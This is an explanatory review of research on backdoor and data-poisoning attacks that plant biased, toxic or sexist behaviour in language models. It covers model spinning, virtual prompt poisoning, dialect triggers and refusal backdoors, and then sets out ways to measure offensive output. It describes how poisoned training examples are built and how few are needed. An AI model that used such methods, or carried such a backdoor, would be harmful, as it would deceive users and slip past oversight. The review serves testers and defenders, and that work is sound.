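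The printed examples suggest that the spin is often only a word or two. In a story about an escaped lion, the model trained for insults calls the animal "lazy", and the model trained for general toxicity calls it a rapist. Both summaries share more words with the human-written summary than the original model's does. ROUGE therefore doesn't detect the change here, and an average over many summaries would hide it. Neither example is sexist in the sense of disparaging women, and the paper has no sexist target.

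#### Where spinning fails and how it spreads

The researchers varied the trigger only for positive summaries. With 15 different names and words, the share of positive summaries rose by 8.4 to 29.5 points, and neither common nor rare triggers worked consistently better. Some failures depend on where in the article the trigger appears, and others on the article itself, because some news is too grim for a summary to be both positive and coherent. In a separate test, a model spun on "Twitter" also changed its output unusually strongly when the input mentioned Facebook, so names related to the trigger can also act as triggers.

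Comparing one model's outputs with and without the trigger can exaggerate what the attacker has added. On a collection of patents, the spun model wrote positive summaries for 91.7% of inputs with the trigger and 44.3% of those without it, a gap of 47 points. The original model's figure was 83.6%, so most of the gap came from the spun model becoming less positive when the trigger was absent, presumably because the effect of B₀ was too strong.

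Spin can also carry over to a victim's model, though in a weaker form. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a spun model to write about 80,000 positive summaries and added them to a clean dataset. A new model trained on the mixture gave positive summaries for 53.7% of triggered articles, compared with 41.2% for an unpoisoned model and 65.3% for the directly spun one. An attacker can therefore spin a model by poisoning its training data, without controlling how the victim trains it. When the victim instead downloaded the spun summariser and trained it further on clean data, only 3.6 points of the effect remained.

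### Training on answers to a hidden instruction

By 2023, a capable language model would write slanted text on request, so an attacker no longer needed a stacked classifier to get it. Yan and colleagues use this ability to plant what they call a virtual prompt. The backdoored model responds to any question about a chosen subject as if the user had added an instruction, such as to describe the subject negatively, even though the instruction appears nowhere in the input.

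In symbols, if x is the user's question, p the hidden instruction and X the set of questions on the chosen subject, the attacker wants

output = response to (x + p) if x is in X, and response to x otherwise.

To make a poisoned example, the researchers have a teacher model answer a question with the instruction attached, then delete the instruction and keep the question and answer. A model trained on enough of these pairs learns the slant without seeing the instruction, and someone who searches the training data for a suspicious instruction won't find one.

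They tested this on Alpaca 7B, an early chatbot built on Meta's Llama model with 52,000 training examples. They replaced 520 of those examples, or 1%. The hidden instruction was to be subtly more negative about Joe Biden, OpenAI or abortion, and they trained a separate model for each. They then wrote 200 test questions per subject, worded differently from the training ones, and used ChatGPT to classify each answer as positive, neutral or negative towards the subject.

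| Share of negative answers | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, unpoisoned | 0.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Alpaca, trained on ordinary answers to the attacker's questions | 0.5% | 4.0% | 8.5% |
| Alpaca, unpoisoned, with the instruction typed into the prompt | 11.0% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| Alpaca, poisoned | 44.5% | 72.0% | 32.0% |
| Teacher model, with the instruction typed into the prompt | 44.0% | 76.5% | 34.0% |

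The second row is a matched control, and it shows that the slanted answers turn the model negative, not the extra training on the subject. The slanted answers also work better than giving the unpoisoned model the instruction openly, and they bring Alpaca close to the level of the much stronger model that wrote them. When the researchers instead trained Alpaca on slanted answers to random questions, the negative share for Biden reached only 10.5%.

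The 44.5% success rate is lower than the rates for word triggers, but the highest possible rate here is well below 100%, because some test questions ask for a plain fact, such as whom Biden served under as vice president, and others ask for his achievements. The attack seems to reach this limit with few poisoned examples. With 26 of them, 26% of the answers about Biden were negative, and with 52, 40% were. Doubling the number from 520 to 1,040 made no further difference.

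GPT-4 rated the poisoned models' answers to general questions 5.0 to 5.2 out of 10, about the same as the unpoisoned model's 5.1. Answers on the trigger subject got worse, falling from 7.3 to 5.3 for Biden. A poisoned model would therefore pass a check of overall quality, but might fail one on the trigger subject. Yan and colleagues also read some of the answers and found the bias hard to recognise without looking things up.

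They also asked the same kinds of question about other, manually chosen topics to test whether the slant spread beyond its target, and they report little effect. These contrast questions are the topic-trigger equivalent of near-miss prompts. In a parallel experiment, the backdoor inserted a harmless line into Python code. The line appeared in 39.6% of answers about Python and 3.0% of answers about Java.

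#### Larger and newer models

Alpaca is a small, old model, and Yan and colleagues found little difference between its versions with 7 and 13 billion weights. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of models. Their 5,000 training examples were mostly passages from books, but up to 2% were hostile answers to questions about Biden, written in the voice of a commentator from a conservative news channel. GPT-4 and GPT-4o reached almost the maximum bias score after training on this mixture through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Among 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, larger ones were generally more susceptible, though Google's Gemma 2 series probably showed the opposite trend.

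Bowen and colleagues scored the models on held-out questions about Biden, which measures how strong the slant is but not whether it is confined to him. Their scenario involves no attacker, only a company that trains a model on news articles without noticing that they are one-sided. By the definitions used here, that is ordinary bias, although an attacker could plant the same examples on purpose and get the same model. Some of the poisoned models in the *ToxScreen* benchmark also turn negative about one person, so people who build detection tools can practise on them.

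### When the builder plants the bias

Das and colleagues poisoned 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the examples, because a builder who plants bias doesn't have to hide a few bad examples among thousands of good ones. They compared topic triggers with word triggers in more than 1,000 evaluations, mostly on the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2. Both kinds of attack used questions on Yan and colleagues' three subjects, but the word attacks added everyday words such as "truck" or "secret" to the questions.

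GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored the negativity of each answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers divided the result by ten. The unpoisoned model scored 0.13. These are the averages over all subjects and poison shares:

| Attack | Trigger | Who wrote the slanted answers | Negative target | Positive target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite (several words needed together) | Words | Llama 2 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
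| EmbedX (alters how the model represents a word) | Words | Llama 2 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Virtual prompt | Topic | GPT-4 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Topic | Llama 2 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Preference training | Topic | Llama 2 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better for planting negative bias, but the table only partly supports this. The virtual prompt clearly did best, but it was also the only attack that trained the model on GPT-4's answers, which the researchers think explains its lead. Ordinary fine-tuning with a topic trigger did no better on average than the word triggers. It had almost no effect when 5% of the data was poisoned, but reached 0.44 for Biden and 0.58 for OpenAI when all of it was.

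Preference training, which shows the model two answers and rewards it for favouring the slanted one, produced the highest score in the study, 0.61 for Biden at a 5% poison share. But that model's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge had fallen from 0.46 to 0.21, which is worse than guessing among four options. The model was broken, so its negativity is not evidence of a usable backdoor.

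The negativity scores also cover only inputs with the trigger. When every training example is a hostile answer about Biden, the data includes no civil answers about anyone else, so the model might have become hostile in general. Contrast questions like Yan and colleagues' would have shown whether it had. The judge is also told to rate how negative the answer is overall, with no mention of the subject, so an answer that defended Biden by attacking his opponents could count as a success.

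One variation matters for how testers read outputs. The researchers had some training answers begin with a normal response and only then turn to the slanted one. For most attacks this made little difference, but it roughly doubled the virtual prompt's score on abortion, from between 0.20 and 0.25 to between 0.46 and 0.52. Someone who reads or scores only the first few sentences of each answer would probably miss a backdoor like that. (The study also tested two defences, both of which weakened the backdoors at some cost.)

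#### Why negative bias was easier to plant

None of the attacks made the model much more positive. The best average was 0.11, compared with 0.13 before any attack. Yan and colleagues had already suggested a reason, that the unpoisoned model is positive to begin with. Alpaca gave positive answers to 82.5% of questions about Biden, and poisoning raised that only to 93.0%.

Das and colleagues accept this but think that positive answers are also harder to learn. Before the attack, the positive training answers had higher perplexity than the negative ones on all three subjects (7.24 against 5.39 for Biden, for example), which means they were less predictable to the model. They also compared the log-probability of each positive answer with that of its negative counterpart, and the negative answers scored higher every time. But a longer text usually has a lower probability whatever its tone, so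 this comparison is hard to interpret without knowing the answers' lengths.

The scoring scale is another possible explanation. Zero means "no negativity", so a neutral answer and a glowing one can both score close to zero, and a model that starts at 0.13 has almost no room to improve. Yan and colleagues counted positive answers separately from neutral ones. On abortion, where there was room to improve, poisoning raised the share of positive answers from 35.5% to 73.0%, a larger change than the rise in negative answers from 10.0% to 32.0%. Positive bias may therefore be hard to plant mainly in models that are already positive, or hard to detect with a scale that measures only negativity.

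The question matters less for sexist output, because contempt is a negative target. But an attacker could also produce sexist text by making a model flatter men, or praise women only for their looks and devotion to their families. A judge that measures hostility would rate much of this text as positive.

### African American Vernacular English as a trigger

A trigger can also be a dialect. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, chose African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which many Black Americans speak. The target behaviour was toxic text built on racial stereotypes about AAVE speakers. Such a trigger is harder for users to avoid than a topic, because few people would think of changing their dialect.

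The researchers picked ten stereotypes about Black Americans, such as that they are criminal or lazy. For each one, GPT-4o wrote prompts in African American Vernacular English, paired with toxic replies that fitted the stereotype. The researchers mixed between 4 and 200 of these pairs with clean examples from a public instruction dataset and fine-tuned several small models. Their main results are for two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

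For testing, they wrote each prompt in both AAVE and Standard American English (SAE), so that only the dialect differed. They scored the replies with Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier. Its scores run from 0 to 1, so the figures below are presumably averages multiplied by 100.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | 1B model: AAVE / SAE | 3B model: AAVE / SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.60 / 0.30 | 5.30 / 0.80 |
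| 4 | 3,800 | 1.01 / 0.04 | 1.75 / 1.66 |
| 40 | 3,960 | 7.99 / 1.79 | 3.42 / 1.21 |
| 200 | 3,996 | 23.84 / 11.5 | 35.07 / 4.47 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 16.58 / 0.35 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.36 / 0.56 | 1.45 / 0.49 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 / 7.40 | 2.43 / 1.82 |

With 200 poisoned examples among about 4,000, both models became much more toxic in reply to AAVE than to the same prompts in standard English. This is decent evidence that a dialect can work as a trigger. The smaller model also became more toxic in reply to standard English, with its score rising from 0.30 to 11.5.

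The rest of the table is erratic. With 200 poisoned examples among 15,000, the smaller model scores 66.1 and the larger one 2.43. The smaller model's score is nearly three times as high with 15,000 clean examples as with 4,000, even though more clean data should dilute the poison or make no difference. Abbas and colleagues suggest that model size and other factors interact in complicated ways. Chance seems at least as likely an explanation, because they give no error bars or repeated runs, and results in other backdoor experiments have varied widely between runs. The 3B model has the higher AAVE score in only three of the six poisoned conditions, although the researchers conclude that larger models are more vulnerable.

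Even without poison, the 3B model in the top row scores 5.30 on AAVE and 0.80 on standard English, a difference that reflects ordinary bias. Its AAVE score is lower than 5.30 in four of the six poisoned conditions. There is no unpoisoned result for the set of 15,000 clean examples, so the poison's contribution to the scores in the bottom three rows is unknown.

#### Stereotypes that the classifier missed

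GPT-4o also judged the replies to AAVE prompts, looking for the ten stereotypes and rating bias from 1 to 5. At the 5% poison share, it found stereotypes in 72% of the 3B model's replies and gave an average rating of 3.6. It also found them in conditions where Detoxify's score was close to zero. Abbas and colleagues infer that a model can stereotype people in polite language that a toxicity classifier doesn't detect. They are surely right, and the same applies to sexism.

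The GPT-4o results are weak evidence about the backdoor, though. For Mistral 7B, another of the models, GPT-4o flagged stereotypes in 36% of replies both after 4 poisoned examples and after 200 at the 5% share. For the small Qwen 2.5 model, the figures stayed between 32% and 42%. The tables for these two models have no unpoisoned row, so GPT-4o may have been flagging about a third of the replies regardless of the training. Its instructions listed the ten stereotypes and asked which ones applied, which could bias it toward finding some. All the percentages are even numbers, as they would be with 50 replies per condition, and with so few replies, differences of a few points would not be meaningful.

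Abbas and colleagues also report that the poisoned models used racial slurs when asked to produce racist text, although the poisoned examples contained no slurs and the clean models had refused. They think the poison weakened the models' safeguards, so the models reproduced what they had learned in pre-training. If so, a tester can't assume that a backdoored model will produce only the kind of abuse the attacker wrote. But the researchers also cite work showing that fine-tuning on harmless data can remove safeguards, so the poison may not have been the cause.

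### Triggers about gender

Most work on topic triggers concerns politicians, companies and public controversies. Four searches of research preprints from 2025 onwards found no experiment that backdoored a text generator to produce sexist text. The searches were not exhaustive, but such experiments are evidently rare. The closest studies involve gender in other ways.

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, trained models to refuse harmless requests about a chosen group, in one case men. They also included the same requests about women and non-binary people, with helpful answers, so that the model would learn to react to the group rather than the kind of request. Negative examples make a two-word trigger more precise in the same way. When 1,200 of the 10,000 training examples were used for the attack, four models refused about 88% to 91% of targeted requests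 and about 2% of others. These rates are averages over men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers, so the rates for men alone may differ.

A model like this discriminates by sex without writing anything sexist. Each refusal is a polite apology, so neither a toxicity classifier nor a list of hate words would flag it. A tester can detect the bias only by sending the same request about men and about women and comparing how many the model answers.

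*Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, a 2024 study of models that sort texts into categories, planted gender bias directly. The bias spread beyond the trigger word to words absent from the poisoned examples. The attack was less reliable on paraphrased film reviews, where it succeeded up to about 30% to 40% of the time on two widely used models, BERT and RoBERTa. These models don't write text, but the spread to new words suggests that a tester may find a gendered backdoor without guessing the attacker's exact wording.

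An attacker can also produce gender-biased answers without changing the model. Many chatbots look up documents before answering, and *Bias Amplification in RAG* (2025) found that poisoning those documents made all four models tested, including GPT-4o mini, choose biased answers much more often on a standard set of questions about gender. The operator could undo this by cleaning the document collection, but that would not remove a backdoor in the model's weights.

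Yan and colleagues found OpenAI the easiest subject to turn the model against and abortion the hardest. They suspect that this is because the pre-training data contained a great deal about abortion and rather little about OpenAI, which was then a fairly new name. If they are right, a rough guess is that a backdoor about women in general would behave like the one about abortion, since few subjects appear more often in human writing. An attacker would then get a moderate increase in hostile answers on top of those the model already gives, and a tester would find that increase harder to separate from ordinary bias than sudden hostility towards an obscure brand.

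## Judging whether a single output is offensive or sexist

Every success rate in the experiments above is calculated from many decisions about whether a text was toxic, insulting or negative. To make these decisions, an evaluator writes a definition, chooses a scorer, sets a threshold if the scorer gives a number, and checks the results against people's judgement. It is best to write the definition before reading any triggered outputs, because afterwards it is tempting to adjust it until the suspected trigger seems to have an effect.

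### Writing a definition

Offensive output is text that insults, threatens or demeans somebody, or is otherwise likely to distress the reader. Whether a text is offensive often depends on what came before it. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), a defence against toxic fine-tuning data, therefore judges a chatbot's reply together with the last few turns of the conversation. For example, "That's disgusting" is sympathetic if a customer has just described a blocked drain, but insulting if she has just described her cooking.

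For sexist output, there are published definitions to start from. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, ran a competition to build sexism detectors. They define sexist content as any abuse, open or implied, directed at women because of their gender, or because of their gender combined with another trait such as race or religion. Their annotators found 4,854 sexist posts among 20,000 from Reddit and Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and sorted them into four categories:

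| Category | What it covers | Invented example | Share of sexist posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Plans to harm women, or encouragement to do so | "She'd behave if somebody hit her." | 9% |
| Derogation | Open insults, negative generalisations, dehumanising comparisons | "Women are useless with money." | 47% |
| Animosity | Stereotypes, backhanded compliments, condescension, casual use of gendered insults | "You explain engines so well for a girl." | 34% |
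| Prejudiced discussion | Denying or defending discrimination and mistreatment | "Employers are right to pay mothers less." | 10% |

Sexism and toxicity overlap only partly. About a quarter of the sexist posts belong to types that need no rude words, such as stereotypes, belittling compliments, and arguments for unequal treatment. Conversely, annotators marked 2,098 of the 15,146 non-sexist posts as abuse of some other group. Kirk and colleagues also compared toxicity scores from Perspective API, a Google service, with scores from their own sexism classifier. From each website, they easily collected 1,000 posts whose two scores differed by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Either tool could have been wrong about any of these posts, but the two were clearly measuring different things.

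The category of animosity includes casual gendered insults that aren't meant as an attack on women, and these make up 19% of the sexist posts. Under this taxonomy, a backdoored chatbot that calls every user the same gendered name is sexist, though another evaluator might call it offensive but not sexist. Half of the sample insults in Sun and colleagues' dialogue benchmark contain one such word, so this choice could change a result a great deal. Counting these outputs separately is safest. The definition covers only sexism against women, so a test for contempt towards men would need a wider one.

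Psychologists distinguish between hostile sexism, which openly disparages women, and benevolent sexism, which treats them as pure and in need of men's protection. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that benevolent sexism feels positive to the person expressing it, although it implies that women are weak and less competent. Benevolent sexism can also be more common than hostile sexism. In *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026), two annotators found sexism in 66 of 300 parliamentary speeches, and 38 of the 66 were benevolent but not hostile. A scorer that recognised only hostility would have missed more than half of the sexist speeches. Parliamentary speakers are more polite than most people online, but chatbots are too, so the finding may still be relevant to them.

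A definition should also list what doesn't count. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, a study of Arabic YouTube comments, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) told annotators not to mark praise of women, neutral statements, criticism of a particular woman unrelated to her gender, a woman's own account of mistreatment, or criticism of discrimination. A customer-service chatbot could produce any of these in an ordinary conversation.

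### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

The simplest scorer is a list of forbidden words. Anyone can inspect the list, and unlike most alternatives, it gives the same answer every time. It works well if the target behaviour is a particular slur. But it misses any insult made of ordinary words and flags a listed word even in a reply that only quotes it, as the hate-word list behind Sun and colleagues' benchmark showed.

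A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have rated, and scores new text by how closely it resembles the comments they found toxic. It can catch insults that are missing from word lists, but it still relies heavily on vocabulary. Suppose a man asks a hardware shop's chatbot about a drill for his sister, and it replies, "What a thoughtful brother! She'll be much happier if her husband does the drilling." The reply is sexist, but a toxicity classifier would probably give it a low score because every word is friendly. If a customer reports an incident in the shop, the chatbot might write, "I'm sorry he called you a stupid woman. That was abusive, and you can report it." This reply is appropriate, but a classifier could easily flag it because it repeats the insult.

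Researchers have found both kinds of error. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2023) ran Perspective API on 52,002 replies, and only 13 scored above 0.5. Some of those 13 were harmless answers to questions about language, such as a request for a word to replace "stupid". Classifiers trained specifically to detect sexism make similar errors. In Kirk and colleagues' competition, the ten best systems all missed the same 100 or so of the 970 sexist posts in the test set. The organisers read a sample of the shared errors and found that the missed posts included backhanded compliments, jokes, irony and rarer insults, while the false alarms included posts by women complaining about sexism.

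Cheruvu and colleagues give more recent figures for chatbot replies. They measured recall, the share of harmful texts that a scorer catches, for Perspective API and for OpenAI's moderation service:

| Type of harmful reply | Perspective API | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a toxic message | 84.0% | 69.5% |
| Gives a biased or stereotyped opinion | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Ignores signs of distress, such as talk of self-harm | 19.7% | 36.5% |

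The middle row is the closest to sexism, although it includes bias against any group. Perspective missed half of these replies at the commonly used threshold of 0.5. OpenAI's service did much better on biased opinions but worse on agreement with toxic messages. The test used an older OpenAI model than the company now offers.

#### Errors with dialect

Toxicity classifiers give higher scores to African American English. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a model from Unitary, the company behind Detoxify. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for text in African American English as for text in Standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. These ratios don't show how many texts the model would wrongly flag, because that depends on the threshold. If the ratio of 1.8 held for a harmless sentence that scored 0.30 in Standard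 American English, the African American English version would score 0.54 and cross a threshold of 0.5.

Part of the problem comes from the people who labelled the training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its probable dialect.

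A toxicity classifier that is biased against a dialect can distort any test of a dialect trigger. A chatbot may answer in the user's dialect, and the classifier would then record a rise in toxicity even if none of the replies were abusive. Abbas and colleagues used Detoxify to score their dialect backdoor, so some of the differences they found could have come from the scorer. Human raters who speak the dialect could check this.

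#### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective API, says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will remain active until 31 December 2026 and that it won't help users move to another tool. The service stopped taking requests from new users in February 2026.

Evaluators will still find Perspective API scores in older studies. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or examined the API, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change, so scores from different years may not be comparable. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and a ranking of 37 language models changed order. Hartmann and colleagues also report that the API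 scored only the first 501 characters of each text, or roughly 80 words, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation didn't mention. A backdoored model whose output begins with a normal answer and then becomes hostile, like some of those that Das and colleagues trained, could therefore be scored as non-toxic.

Detoxify is the most popular open replacement, and an evaluator can keep a fixed copy. However, its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so its scores reflect much the same definition of toxicity as the tool it replaces. They also warn in its documentation that it tends to score swearing as toxic whatever the tone or intent. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible. Otherwise, they recommend open classifiers with a recorded version and calibrated scores, meaning scores adjusted to match how often people find such texts toxic.

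### Language models as judges

A language model can also score the output. The evaluator gives it the definition, the conversation and the output, and asks for a yes-or-no answer or a number. The model can apply a definition of sexism that no existing classifier was trained on, and unlike a word list, it can take context into account.

The results are often better than a classifier's. Cheruvu and colleagues used Llama 2 chat models, which Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests, and asked whether it would be safe to continue each conversation. They averaged the answers over ten wordings of the question, because small changes in wording can change the verdict. To compare scorers they used F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are harmful:

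F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The best Llama models averaged an F1 of 90.3%, compared with 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation service and 70% for Perspective.

Sexism seems to be harder to judge. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 OpenAI model, on comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. It scored 0.799 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 for sexist and non-sexist comments. AraBERT, a much smaller model they had trained on several thousand labelled comments, scored 0.771. Dialect made a difference here too. GPT-5.6 Terra scored about 0.84 on the Moroccan comments but only 0.74 on the Egyptian ones. Four language models built for Arabic did worse than AraBERT, and the best of them scored slightly below a simple word-counting method on the three dialects combined.

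The two leading models scored similarly but made opposite mistakes. AraBERT missed implied and benevolent sexism, while GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many harmless comments about gender, such as religious advice on modest dress and neutral debate about gender roles. Giving GPT-5.6 Terra the annotators' definition reduced these false positives but didn't eliminate them.

Such false alarms could badly distort a test of a topic trigger. If the suspected trigger is any question about women, most of the triggered outputs will discuss gender and most of the others won't. A judge that is too quick to flag talk about gender would then make a model with no backdoor appear to have one. Before trusting the judge, an evaluator should try it on harmless answers about the same topic.

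A judge's verdicts may also be hard to reproduce. Bazaid and Zubiaga ran GPT-5.6 Terra three times on every comment because users can't turn off the randomness in its answers. Companies can change a model without changing its name, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. An evaluator should at least publish the judge's exact version, settings and full prompt.

### Human raters

People are the final authority on what is offensive, but they disagree a lot. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study, three native speakers of its dialect labelled each comment, and they split two to one on 34.1% of the comments. One annotator labelled 32.4% of their comments sexist, and another labelled 55.3%. Some of that gap reflects differences between the three sets of comments, but the rates differed by 22 percentage points even among the three Moroccans, who all read the same set.

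The annotators seem to have understood the task but applied different thresholds. Carelessness doesn't explain their disagreement, because every annotator correctly labelled at least 95% of the 450 clear-cut comments that the researchers had hidden in the work. Annotators also repeated their earlier verdict 93.4% of the time when comments came up again.

It therefore matters who the raters are. Kirk and colleagues used only women, because women are the people this abuse targets, and had experts settle disagreements. Even so, when they rechecked 100 posts that all ten leading systems had apparently misclassified, they decided that 24 of the labels were mistaken. These posts were unusually difficult, so the error rate for the whole dataset is probably lower. On racism, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2022 study in which annotators who held more racist beliefs tended to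 be lenient towards anti-Black language and harsh towards African American English.

An evaluator who uses human raters should show each output to at least three people, keep their individual votes, and include some clear-cut examples to check that they are paying attention. A unanimous vote is stronger evidence that a reply is sexist than a two-to-one vote, and a majority label hides the difference. The raters also shouldn't know which outputs came from triggered prompts. The evaluator can easily hide a trigger word by deleting it from the prompt before showing them the conversation, but hiding a trigger topic is nearly impossible because the reply reveals it.

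### Setting a threshold

To classify an output as offensive from a classifier's score, someone has to choose a threshold. Hartmann and colleagues explain that a Perspective score of 0.7 doesn't correspond to how severe the text is, how common such text is, or the share of people who would object to it. Jigsaw scaled the scores to an artificial dataset that was half toxic and half not. Researchers have often used thresholds of 0.5 or 0.7 without giving a reason, and some don't report the threshold at all.

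Raising a classifier's threshold usually raises its precision and lowers its recall. Cheruvu and colleagues trained a classifier to evaluate their attacks and tuned it to avoid false alarms. On ordinary offensive language, it has 91.3% precision and 59.9% recall, for an F1 of 0.72. If the precision and recall were swapped, the F1 would be the same, but about four in ten of the texts it flagged would be false alarms. Low recall makes a backdoor look weaker than it is. Low precision inflates the accidental trigger rate and can make a clean model look suspicious.

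The best way to choose a threshold is to have people label a few hundred outputs from the kind of system under test, check how well several thresholds match those labels, and fix one before the main test. The same threshold must be used for triggered and ordinary prompts. Readers need to know if a result disappears when the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.6.

### When the attack and the grade share a classifier

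A classifier's scores are unreliable for judging a model that was trained to raise them, as in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's model spinning. If the classifier wrongly scores the word "prison" as abusive, this training can teach a summariser to mention prisons, and the attack will look successful even though no reader would be offended.

The GPT-2 experiment has a milder form of this problem. Zhang and colleagues took the 1,600 insults for their poisoned examples from a public collection, keeping only sentences that their toxicity classifier rated as toxic with a confidence above 0.7. They then used the same classifier to count toxic responses. Because the model learned from insults that this classifier easily recognises, the classifier was very likely to recognise the results too. An attacker who had chosen politely sexist sentences would probably have got a much lower score for an equally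 successful attack.

A second classifier is a useful check only if it is independent of the first. Detoxify and Perspective were both trained on Jigsaw's labels and may well share the same mistakes. A language model judge's independence is also doubtful if the model helped write the poisoned examples, as GPT-4o did in Abbas and colleagues' dialect experiment. Human raters avoid this problem, and they don't have to read every output.

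### Correcting a classifier's count

An evaluator can have people check a sample of the outputs and use the result to correct the classifier's total. Let q be the share of outputs that the classifier flags, a the share of flagged outputs that people judge toxic, and b the share of unflagged outputs that people judge toxic. Then

corrected rate = q · a + (1 − q) · b

The first term keeps the flagged outputs that people agree with, and the second adds those that the classifier missed.

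Zhang and colleagues carried out a human check of this kind. They showed 40 GPT-2 responses to crowdworkers, half of them from triggered prompts and half from clean ones. The average toxicity rating was 93% for the responses in their "toxic" group and 2% for the "non-toxic" group, which appear to be the classifier's verdicts. With the single-noun trigger and partial tuning, the classifier had flagged 97.0% of responses to triggered prompts and 3.4% of responses to clean ones. The corrected rates are:

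- with the trigger, 0.970 × 0.93 + 0.030 × 0.02 = 0.903, or about 90.3%
- without it, 0.034 × 0.93 + 0.966 × 0.02 = 0.051, or about 5.1%

The backdoor is still obvious, but the accidental trigger rate has risen by half. Although people disagreed with the classifier on only 2% of the unflagged responses, nearly all the responses to clean prompts were unflagged, so even a small percentage of misses raises that rate considerably.

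These corrected figures are very uncertain because the raters saw only 40 responses. The 2% must be a share of individual votes, since even one response out of fewer than 40 would be more than 2.5%. If 20 of the responses were unflagged and none of them was toxic, a true miss rate of 14% would still produce such a sample about one time in twenty, and it would put the accidental trigger rate near 17% instead of 5.1%. To be similarly confident that fewer than 1% of a classifier's unflagged outputs are toxic, an evaluator would need to check about 300 of them and find no toxic ones.

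The sample is also almost no use for judging flagged responses to clean prompts, because 20 clean prompts, at a rate of 3.4%, would produce fewer than one on average. The 93% therefore comes almost entirely from triggered prompts, where most flagged responses probably did contain a planted insult. With clean prompts, a larger share of the flags could be false alarms. The solution is to draw four samples, flagged and unflagged outputs from both triggered and clean prompts, and to calculate a and b separately for each kind of prompt.

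A grader's error rates on one set of texts can't be assumed to hold for another. Cheruvu and colleagues trained a second grader to detect subtler harms, such as biased opinions. It caught 59.7% of the toxic examples in its own test, yet it flagged 79.8% of the replies from one poisoned chatbot. At the test's detection rate, it would have flagged only about 60% of the replies even if all of them were toxic. False alarms are unlikely to explain the difference, because it flagged just 10% of replies from the unpoisoned version. The grader must have caught a larger share of the chatbot's toxic replies than of the toxic test examples, perhaps because the researchers had trained it on the same data that they used for the attack.

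### Using paired prompts to find sexism across many outputs

Some sexism is impossible for a classifier or even a careful human reader to detect from a single output. For example, a hardware shop's chatbot might suggest hiring a professional when a woman asks how to put up a shelf. That could be good advice, but it is sexist if men who ask the same question get instructions.

Paired prompts can reveal such a pattern. The evaluator writes each prompt twice and changes only the gender, as in "My sister wants to put up a shelf. What does she need?" and "My brother wants to put up a shelf. What does he need?" The evaluator can record a toxicity score, but a concrete outcome is often better, such as whether the chatbot gives instructions, recommends a professional or refuses to help.

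Suppose an evaluator runs 200 pairs, with these invented results:

| | Recommends a professional to the brother | Gives the brother instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a professional to the sister | 12 | 38 |
| Gives the sister instructions | 8 | 142 |

The chatbot sends the sister to a professional in 50 cases and the brother in 20, a gap of 15 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether this gap could be chance, using only the 46 pairs in which the two answers differ. If gender made no difference, those pairs should split about evenly, 23 each way. A split as uneven as 38 to 8 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The test needs a fair number of pairs because text generators vary their answers anyway, so a single differing pair could be due to chance.

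Researchers have used the same idea to test models without generating any text. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, compared two popular collections of sentence pairs, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. One sentence in each pair fits a stereotype and the other reverses it, for example by saying that washing the dishes was the husband's duty instead of the wife's. The researchers hide each word w of a sentence s in turn and ask the model how probable that word is, given the rest:

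score(s) = Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | the other words of s)

If the stereotyped sentence gets the higher score in more than half of the pairs, they count the model as biased.

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs ought to rank models similarly, but the correlation between their results was only 0.325, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. With so few models compared, that could easily have been chance. Many of the original pairs were badly made: some changed an adjective instead of the gender, and one compared women with house burglars. After the researchers edited the pairs so that only the gender changed, the correlation rose to 0.447. StereoSet also focused on personality traits and CrowS-Pairs on behaviour. When the researchers balanced the mix of stereotypes as well, the correlation reached 0.667.

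An evaluator's own pairs can have the same flaws. Changing "Emily" to "DeShawn" alters the apparent race as well as the gender, so "sister" and "brother" are safer than names. Prompts only about careers could also miss a model that gives men and women equal career advice but gives women condescending answers about money or machinery.

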